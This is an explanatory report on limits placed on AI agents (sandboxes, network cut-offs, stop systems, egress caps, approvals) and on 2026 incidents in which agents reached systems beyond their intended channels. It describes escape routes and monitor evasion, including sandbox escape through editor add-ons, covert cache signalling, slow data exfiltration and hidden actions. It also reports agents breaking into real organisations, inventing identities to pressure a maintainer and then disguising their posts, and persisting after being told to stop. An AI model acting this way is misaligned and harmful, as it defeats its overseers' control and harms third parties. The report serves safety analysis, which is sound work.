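Codex's sandbox still leaves a way out, as OpenAI points out. Codex could hide malicious code in an add-on stored in the project folder, such as one that formats code whenever the user saves a file. The user's editor then runs the add-on outside the sandbox, with the editor's own access. The user may not see the edit when checking the list of changes, because the list often leaves out the folder where add-ons are kept. Limiting the agent's network access doesn't prevent this, because the user's own software makes the connection.

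When Codex runs on OpenAI's computers, setup scripts have full internet access, but the agent starts work with access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Passwords supplied for the setup are removed before the agent starts. The user can turn access on and restrict it to particular websites and kinds of request.

One reason for such restrictions is prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Another is that an agent sends information whenever it reads a web page, because it has to send the page's address. An address can easily hold a 50-bit password, which takes only ten characters from a set of 32 symbols. An agent with "read-only" access to the whole web can therefore still pass a secret to anyone who runs a website.

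Other limits depend on who is asking. Axios reported in September 2026 that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests and that OpenAI reserves the full features for a small group of testers. This barrier is weaker than a missing network connection because the model still has the ability, and the protection depends on recognising a dangerous request however it is worded.

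### The pause in tool use

OpenAI cut off its models' tools in an emergency twice in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the lab immediately stopped running its most advanced models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided job by job what could resume.

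On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. OpenAI then went further and paused training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models wherever those uses involved tools, a term it defined broadly.

OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming training and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October.

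But the models did not get all their old channels back. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, in what it calls an "offline world". This is a stored copy of part of the web where models can still learn to search, browse and use applications, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). An agent that fills in a form there can't send it to a real government office or shop. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

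OpenAI intends to keep the live internet out of training until its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't said what improvements that would take. Without published criteria, if OpenAI relaxes the limit, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so because its safeguards improved or because a competitor was getting ahead.

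Anthropic took a similar step in October 2026, when it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The company is also fixing training environments that rewarded models for working around restrictions on their tools. This may matter as much as the restriction, because limits give less protection against a model that has learned in training to look for gaps in them.

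The pause is good evidence that a developer can impose this kind of limit quickly and later restore some channels without restoring all of them. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the models were running on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the pause didn't take a service away from customers. If hospitals or banks had depended on the same model for daily work, stopping its tools for 11 days might have caused serious harm, and the company would have been under more pressure to delay the pause.

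### Offline does not mean sealed

OpenAI needs some connections to its research computers to run and watch the experiments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept links for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI then told teams of agents to look for ways out, and they gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services.

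The agents also sent messages across barriers meant to isolate them. They changed data in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs may share, and other agents read the message by timing how long data took to load. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973. A list of every network connection would not have revealed it.

OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the company's monitors detecting it. This result is useful but weaker than finding no route at all, and it depends on how well the monitors work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had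 patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

The search for ways out also benefited others by uncovering a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression program that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's maintainers then released new versions. The ability to find such flaws would also help a system trying to escape, so OpenAI ran the tests on isolated copies of its infrastructure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026).

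### Rate limits and stopping times

The most common limits on speed are commercial. OpenAI sells a Plus plan for Codex at $20 a month, and Pro plans from $100 a month with rate limits 5 or 20 times those of Plus. These limits share out computing power and bring in revenue. They cap what one account can do, but a customer can pay to raise the cap, whatever the agent is connected to. A safety limit would depend on what the agent is connected to, so an agent that drafts emails could reasonably have a much higher limit than one that deletes databases.

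OpenAI has also shortened the time it takes to stop a system. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, which covers the computers it uses for research. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). If someone or something orders the job to stop, the software stops generating output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, every job stops.

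Those 35 seconds are only the last part of the time term in the harm-before-stop formula. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. An agent that takes one action a second could take 3,600 actions during that hour, and 35 more while the stop took effect. OpenAI is working to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, which would lower the total by only about 1%.

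Control Room could help much more if automatic monitors stopped jobs without waiting for staff, which its design allows. More false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work. Stopping the model's output may not stop a program the model has already started, so an operator needs a separate way to shut the program down.

### Egress limits on model weights

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a computer or network in a given time. Anthropic announced such limits, meant to make a model's weights harder to steal, when it adopted stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The method relies on a thief having to move an enormous file, while most legitimate traffic out of the same computers is much smaller.

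If a model's weights occupy 1 terabyte, copying them out takes 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second, or 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second.

| What leaves | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Time at 100 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| The same weights compressed to a quarter of the size | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 10 megabytes of program code | 10 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

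The limit gives defenders time to notice the theft, so its value depends on how quickly they do. If they cut the connection after a day, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second will have copied 8.6% of the file, which is probably of little use without the rest. At 100 megabytes a second, the thief would have copied the whole file many hours earlier.

Compression weakens the protection, because a thief may accept a slightly worse copy of the model in exchange for a much smaller file. Sending the data slowly also weakens it. Someone who sends 10 gigabytes a day, about a tenth of what the slower limit allows, would need 100 days to send the full terabyte but might never trigger an alarm designed to detect unusual bursts. The operator therefore needs to track the total amount of data sent out over months as well as the current rate.

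A single limit on all the data leaving a company would be impractical. At about four characters a token, 1 megabyte a second carries roughly 250,000 tokens, enough for 2,500 copies of a model each writing 100 tokens a second. A large AI company serves far more people than that. It has to exempt its answers to users from the tight limit, apply the limit to all other outgoing data, and make sure nobody can disguise the model's weights as answers.

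As the last row of the table shows, this method can't protect the program code used to train a model, which may also be worth stealing but would take only seconds to send out. Like the Orange Book's thresholds, the method protects data that are valuable only in bulk.

### Rules that treat the interface as a source of risk

The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security lists features of a model's setting ("affordances") that developers of the most advanced models have to consider when they look for serious risks. These include the model's access to tools, computing power and physical systems, how far it can be scaled up (for example, through fast responses or many copies running in parallel), the level of human oversight, and how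 the developer releases it.

The code covers speed and most of what an interface consists of, but it asks developers to take these things into account without setting a maximum for any of them. A developer that has properly assessed the risk could conclude that a model with a thousand parallel copies and full internet access is acceptable. This leaves room for judgement where nobody knows the right number, but it makes the code much weaker than an aviation rule that specifies how far a control surface may move.

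Stix and colleagues propose a more concrete procedure, which goes through a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions in turn. Applied to the purchasing agent from earlier sections, it would look roughly like this:

- For the deployment context, the company asks whether the setting is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Office supplies for an accountant are not high-stakes, but medicines for a hospital are.
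- For the affordances, it asks whether the agent needs each one, and what else that affordance would make possible. An email account lets the agent chase a late delivery, but also lets it write to anyone in the world.
- For the permissions, it allows only what the task requires. The agent might write only to approved suppliers, and ask a person before it spends more than $500.

The middle step is the most demanding because Stix and colleagues want people to consider every action an affordance could enable. People can do that for a button, but not for a web browser or a computer that can run any program. In practice, a company could list only the worst consequences it can think of and block those. The procedure therefore gives more assurance for narrow tools than for general ones, which is a good reason to choose narrow tools when they are sufficient.

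### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires one for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Part of the evidence comes from large-scale attempts to break out of the containment.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims based on a system's capabilities from claims based on its constraints, among other types. "This model cannot write a working attack on a bank" is a capability claim, while "This agent cannot lose more than $15,000 before someone stops it" is a constraint claim. A reviewer can check much of the constraint claim by reading the agent's settings and multiplying the relevant figures.

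Better software around a model can overturn a claim about what the model can't do, as happened when GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose after a change of harness. A claim about a constraint stays true for a better model only if that model can't get around the constraint, and it fails as soon as someone adds a channel that the claim didn't account for. Relying on both kinds of claim is safer than relying on either alone, though a very capable system could defeat both at once.

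Lee and colleagues note that when a company rents a model, the supplier may update it without the company's control, so the system that passed the company's safety review may not be the one running a month later. A spending limit that the company enforces on its own account stays in place after such an update. Limits outside the model are therefore useful even to a company that trusts its supplier.

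### Limits on groups of agents

Agents that work in a group can also affect one another. If every pair in a group of 100 agents can exchange messages, an operator has 4,950 connections to watch, and one agent's mistake or malicious instruction can reach all the others directly. Routing every message through one central checkpoint reduces the number of connections to 100 and lets the operator read, delay or block any message in one place.

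A bounded group would also need a fixed number of members and a single cap on any shared account, as with copies of the purchasing agent.

OpenAI's rule that agents may communicate only with authorised partners is a limit of this type. The cache experiment shows how hard the rule is to enforce when agents are very good at hacking and share hardware. Giving each agent its own processor would remove that channel but leave many machines idle. For ordinary office agents, the central checkpoint is probably worth having anyway, because most of them will make mistakes far more often than they try to signal through a processor.

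### Caps on computing speed

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes legal limits of 10²⁷ calculations for training an AI system and 10²⁰ calculations a second for running it. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI. The second limit would restrict how much reasoning a system could do in a given time.

The cap is very high for present models. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion calculations to produce one. Under the cap, it could produce 500 million tokens a second, enough for 5 million copies writing at 100 tokens a second each. The cap would not slow down a single copy of a model of this size, but it would restrict enormous deployments, or future systems that need far more calculation for each step.

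A much lower cap would slow individual copies too, but slowing a system prevents harm only when its task has a deadline. Slowing AI down in general might also give people time to repair software, understand new models and write rules.

Proposed hardware throttling would build the speed limit into the chips. For example, a chip might run at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence, and slow down when the licence expires. The limit would then apply even if the computer's owner didn't want it, which no software setting can guarantee.

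A chip can count calculations but can't easily detect their purpose, so throttling would slow a medical project as much as a criminal one. Owners could also make up for some of the loss by adding chips. If every chip runs at a tenth of its speed, ten times as many chips restore the total throughput, though restoring the speed of a single copy of a model is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Owners also physically possess the chips and can take as long as they like to tamper with them. Throttling looks most useful for slowing very large projects, whose owners would need to buy a noticeable number of extra chips.

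### What the limits cost

A coding agent without a network connection can't download the libraries a program needs. The user has to install them beforehand or interrupt the agent's work to allow the download. Either takes little effort, but the need arises often because most modern software depends on code other people have written.

Approvals take up the user's attention and, more importantly, delay the task. Suppose an agent's task takes 30 minutes of computing and includes 12 actions that need permission. If the user is in meetings and takes 15 minutes on average to respond, the task takes three and a half hours. The user could respond faster by watching the screen, but then they might as well do part of the work themselves.

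Developers face larger costs. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards for research computers brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, so a company that spends $100 million on running them would need about another $20 million. Anthropic discontinued some public evaluations or moved them offline. Offline tests reveal less, because a stored copy of the web can't show how a model deals with today's news or with a person who replies.

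Complete separation would cost still more. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said physically disconnecting AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubted that the extra security would justify this. His doubt is reasonable for today's research, but whether the security is worth it depends on how much damage an escape could do, which is likely to grow as models get better at hacking.

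The 11-day pause seems a small burden by comparison. It took up about 3% of a year, and the computers could presumably do other work in the meantime. Permanent limits are a greater burden because they apply every day, including days when nothing would have gone wrong, which also makes them the most tempting to remove.

### How users loosen their own limits

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, reports data on how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without requiring approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

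Anthropic interprets this to mean that people move from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a sensible use of their attention, and the higher rate of interruptions suggests that they haven't stopped watching. Some of the difference might also arise because people who distrust the agent give up before they reach 750 sessions. But stepping in works only when harm unfolds slowly enough to interrupt, and someone watching PocketOS's agent would have had nine seconds to do so.

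Users who approve a request haven't necessarily paid attention to it, either. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its requests for permission. We would expect a high figure, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But a person who refused 7% of requests at random would produce the same figure, so it can't be used to tell whether users refuse the right ones.

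Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, until April 2026, users of OpenAI's agent Codex could choose between a default mode that asked for approval frequently and a "Full Access" mode in which the environment enforced no rules. Many of the interruptions were for mundane things, such as running a simple script, and frustrated users switched to Full Access.

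A stricter default can therefore leave people less safe on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent carries 1 unit of risk under strict limits, 2 under moderate limits and 20 without limits. If strict limits lead 30% of users to switch all limits off, the average risk is 6.7 units. If moderate limits lead only 5% to do so, the average is 2.9. This can happen only where users are free to switch the limits off. An employer or developer who can prevent that gets the full benefit of strict limits, along with all their drawbacks.

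OpenAI had a separate AI agent review the requests. In an example based on OpenAI's own use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, so only 3 actions reached the user. At 20 seconds per request, the user would spend one minute on decisions instead of four hours.

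A person is likely to give 3 requests more thought than 720, so sending them fewer may improve their decisions. The weakness is that the reviewer alone decides the other requests. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer catches many of the actions people would want stopped, so it misses some. If an agent made mistakes similar to the reviewer's, the reviewer would approve them and no person would check.

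### When output outruns review

People also lose control of a limit when the work grows faster than their ability to check it. In July 2026, He et al. reported on 802 developers whose output with AI grew faster than the review of that output. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, describes the pattern similarly, saying that gains in throughput move work into review and maintenance without removing it.

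Suppose a company's programmers write 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 110. If AI doubles the programmers' output to 200, unreviewed changes pile up at 90 a week, reaching 900 after ten weeks. To keep up, the company can hire reviewers, limit the programmers' output or spend about half as long reviewing each change. The last option is the easiest because no one has to approve it and the rule that a person reviews every change formally remains in place.

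Automated review can take over part of the work, and may be better than a tired person at finding routine errors. The company would then rely on AI both to write the code and to check it. A weekly cap on how many changes the agents may submit would keep the reviewers' job possible, but would sacrifice much of the speed the company bought the agents for.

### Widening that needs no effort from the system

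People may loosen the limits on an AI system even if the system never seeks more access. For example, a company might loosen the limits on its purchasing agent over a year. At first the agent only suggests orders, and a manager places them. After 200 good suggestions, the manager lets it place small orders itself. Deliveries sometimes arrive late, so the company gives it an email account to ask about them. Suppliers send invoices to that account, and paying them by hand is tedious, so the company gives the agent access to payments.

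Each decision is reasonable at the time, but together they create a risk that none had alone. A fraudster can now email the agent a false invoice, and the agent can pay it. The company would have caught this if it had reviewed all the channels together, but it considered only the newest one.

The manager's evidence was also weaker than it seemed. By the usual statistical standard, an agent that makes 200 good suggestions in a row could still have an error rate as high as about 1.5%. At 50 orders a day, that would mean about five bad orders a week. The 200 suggestions were also evidence only of how well the agent chose supplies, not of how it would respond to a dishonest email.

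Competition also pushes companies to loosen limits. If one company's agent stops for approval and a rival's doesn't, customers who value speed will tend to choose the rival's, and most of them will never see the accident that the approval would have prevented. The company that keeps the limit bears the whole burden of it but shares the benefit with other people, such as those whose data the agent might have leaked. Boeing faced comparable pressure when it avoided presenting MCAS as a new system.

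Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic incentives to lead people to deploy more capable systems in more important settings, with broader affordances and permissions. They argue that unless people manage this deliberately, society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a system with bad goals or a malfunction, so giving AI systems good goals would not remove the danger entirely. The argument is theoretical and gives no probabilities, though the habits of people who use coding agents suggest that users do grant a system more freedom as they get used to it.

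Companies can counter this drift by making permissions expire. If the purchasing agent's access to payments lapses after 90 days, someone has to decide whether the agent still needs it, and can review the agent's other channels at the same time. Busy people may renew permissions as automatically as they approve requests. But if they forget about an expiring permission, the agent loses that access instead of keeping it indefinitely.

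## Incidents in which AI systems acted beyond their intended channels

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly reached computers and people that their operators had not meant them to reach. In some cases the operator left a channel open by mistake, or opened one for a test without foreseeing how the system would use it. In others the system obtained the channel on its own. Only these latter cases show a system widening its own interface, but many of the incidents have more than one cause.

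### Channels left open by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into a made-up company's computers and find hidden text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other. In six runs, Claude models used basic techniques to break into the systems of three real organisations.

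The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked one organisation in four separate runs, and each time it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted early in its run that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A newer internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

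Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. That seems a fair account of how the models got onto the internet, but Mythos 5 also added channels of its own. To publish a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, it needed an account there, which required an email address. After several failed attempts to get an address, it found an email provider that would accept it and opened both accounts.

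The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that Claude had not known existed, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. A rate limit of one upload a day would have allowed all of this, because other people's machines fetched and ran the package automatically.

Telling a model that it has no internet access does not limit its access. An employee of a security company writes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* that the technology enforced different boundaries from those the instructions described. Here the instruction probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real computers as fictional.

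The 20 September incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause also began with an operator's error, a misconfigured network service. The model still had to find and use the gap, so the case falls between a channel left open and one the system obtained.

### Internet access that testers granted

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks in July. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, but nobody told them what else they could or couldn't do online. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

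Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. That implies Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These percentages are rough, especially because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. The incident is a rare test outside the laboratory of whether an AI system can persuade a particular person to give it access. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human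 vigilance.

Agents also left information on the internet that other agents used. One publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents reused them. OpenAI adds that Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. A company that limits its agents to communicating with authorised partners therefore also has to consider what those agents can read from strangers.

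AISI found that an error in some of the task descriptions had led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reported on 23 October that Mythos 5 was very hard to turn away from the attack once it had begun. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people wasn't enough. An operator who hopes to stop a system with a new instruction should also have a way to cut it off.

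A system with ordinary web access can cause trouble without breaking into anything. Associated Press reports that Anthropic had asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a public form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

In October, testers at the research company Trajectory Labs lost control of a group of agents. They had told the agents to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to stop trying. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the benchmark. The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site. Some agents recognised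 the copy and went back to the original, and when they found direct access blocked, they tried other routes.

The testers gave the agents internet access, but the agents found their way back to the live site on their own. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The instructions were extreme, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. It still suggests that giving agents a copy of a website protects the live site only if the agents cannot reach the original.

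### Channels that systems obtained

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the clearest case of AI systems gaining channels they were not given. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It ran each agent on a virtual computer with no access to the internet or to the other agents, but let it install software from a service inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used this service first to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

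METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them, more than half, joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. Reading other agents' messages may have drawn the 700 into the attack, but agents that were already looking for a way to cheat were probably also the most likely to find the board.

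Once online, the agents took over a computing environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal said that the customer had left the environment open to anyone on the internet. The agents then found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, used them to run code on its servers, and eventually gained administrator-level control of several groups of its machines. Between 13 and 19 July, they also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

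This is the best evidence so far for Jackson's escalation hypothesis, because one widening of the agents' channels led to another several times within days. But two of the steps depended on mistakes by outsiders, so the agents' skill explains only part of the escalation.

The agents had used an earlier message board since May, and by 4 July their activity had taken down the software service. OpenAI's security team then blocked a known route to the internet and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route. The people leading the repair hadn't known that the agents were communicating, although another team at OpenAI had seen signs of it in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

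OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out how to cheat within four hours but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because the scorer didn't make the check they expected.

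Even so, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others deliberately risked failing their own test to gather information for the rest. METR says the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Testing one isolated agent would therefore have underestimated what the group could do.

METR's inquiry covered 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the damage. OpenAI provided the account of the earlier message boards and of the later attack on its own network.

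Another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website while researching medical spending at the company's request, rather than during a hacking test. It was running without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said in a statement that its models had been trying to look up answers and that it had found no sign of access to patient records.

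The agent apparently needed the web for its task, so the channel it gained was access to the portal's server. The case is worrying because the task was so ordinary. Associated Press reports that the research lab Transluce found similar but unsuccessful attempts on a Canadian government archive in May and June. Transluce couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI.

On 2 November, WorkOS, which makes software for developers, disclosed that someone had gained access to an internal sales tool and taken customer records. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that on 6 November the company attributed the break-in to an AI agent, after a security researcher came forward and said the agent had escaped from an isolated test environment. If that is right, the agent found its own way out of the test environment, but WorkOS had also left the sales tool open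 to the public. Victims may not be able to tell a runaway agent from a criminal, so earlier incidents of this kind may be on record as ordinary hacking.

### How fast the systems acted

The speed of these incidents came largely from the number of agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Over two days, 17,000 events would be about six a minute, which a small team of people could match. At Epoch AI's site, the 40 agents made 36,411 requests to a test page in three hours, or about 3.4 a second in total and one every 12 seconds per agent.

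People could not have kept up with what the agents wrote, either. One person spending 10 seconds on each of the 70,000 items on the message board would need 24 eight-hour days to read them all. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

High request rates also appear when people direct the attack. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. At the campaign's peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several a second, while people made only a few important decisions in each attack. This was misuse rather than a system exceeding what its users wanted, but it shows that a fast campaign can need little human attention. Anthropic ended the campaign over about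 ten days by banning accounts as it found them.

A single agent can also be too fast for a person who is watching. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described an agent that started deleting her email even though she had told it to check with her before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She thought the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space. Yue had given the agent access to her inbox, and her instruction, held in its memory, was the only safeguard against the deletions. A setting that blocked deletions without confirmation would have remained in force after the conversation was condensed.

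### What stopped them

In most cases, the agents had been active for days or months before anyone responsible for them noticed.

| Case | How the extra channel became available | Time before operator or victim noticed | What drew attention | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Left open by mistake; one model then added accounts | About three months for the earliest | A review of old runs after OpenAI's disclosure | The registry removed the package; one model stopped itself; no known intervention in the other four runs |
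| AISI's tests | Opened by testers | Three days | Unusual outgoing data | Staff ended all runs within an hour; a maintainer had refused the code |
| Hugging Face | Obtained, with help from outsiders' mistakes | 11 days at OpenAI, from the start of the main message board | An alert about unusual account activity | Many runs ended, Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI later stopped the tests |
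| Medicare portal | Obtained | Up to 54 days | A review of old runs | No known intervention |
| WorkOS | Obtained, according to the researcher; the sales tool was open to the public | Five days | An unusual number of queries | WorkOS removed public access to the tool |

These delays are the time term in the harm-before-stop formula, and they are much longer than the hour or so a company might plan for. AISI shut everything down within an hour of its alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the break-in and then took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. Its email went unread for a day and a half.

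WorkOS noticed because of the volume of queries. AISI's alert was triggered by data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent that made fewer queries or used an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

Outsiders stopped much of this activity. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The police website in Philadelphia marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it. These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system's surroundings can hinder it. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and neither had the Australian government.

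The attack on Hugging Face wound down partly because large numbers of agents stopped running early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they stopped. If they had used up their allotted time or tokens, an ordinary budget that nobody had set with an attack in mind limited the damage more than the isolation did.

### How far the incidents can be generalised

Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, because each depends on the test conditions. Anthropic reviewed many kinds of test, and a model can break into a real company only when it has a way to reach one. AISI gave every agent internet access, a difficult task and no filters against hacking. OpenAI reviewed "billions" of runs and published a handful of cases, but we can't calculate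 a rate without knowing how many others it found.

There have probably been more incidents than the published cases show, because companies mostly find the kinds of incidents they look for. Anthropic, for example, began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search a developer's training data for similar events, which would help establish how often they happen. Ordinary use is less dangerous than the published cases suggest, since most of them involved hacking tests, models without their usual safeguards, or impossible tasks.

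It is also unclear whether the problem gets worse as models improve. In Anthropic's tests, the newest model was the only one to stop once it recognised a real target, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases. In September, AISI found the opposite trend among OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors, in 29.2% of runs compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. The simulation is better evidence than the incidents for comparing models, because AISI could put each model in the same situation. A model's persistence may matter as much as its skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. It failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed,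 and OpenAI paused internal access to it.

The incidents show that current systems can widen their own interfaces, but not that a system could go on doing so indefinitely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face widened their access at least five times, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack faded as their runs ended. They were also working against networks that nobody had prepared to resist them. The closest thing to a repeat under stronger defences is OpenAI's later test of its offline research network. Agents again reached the internet, but the company says they could not easily do so undetected.
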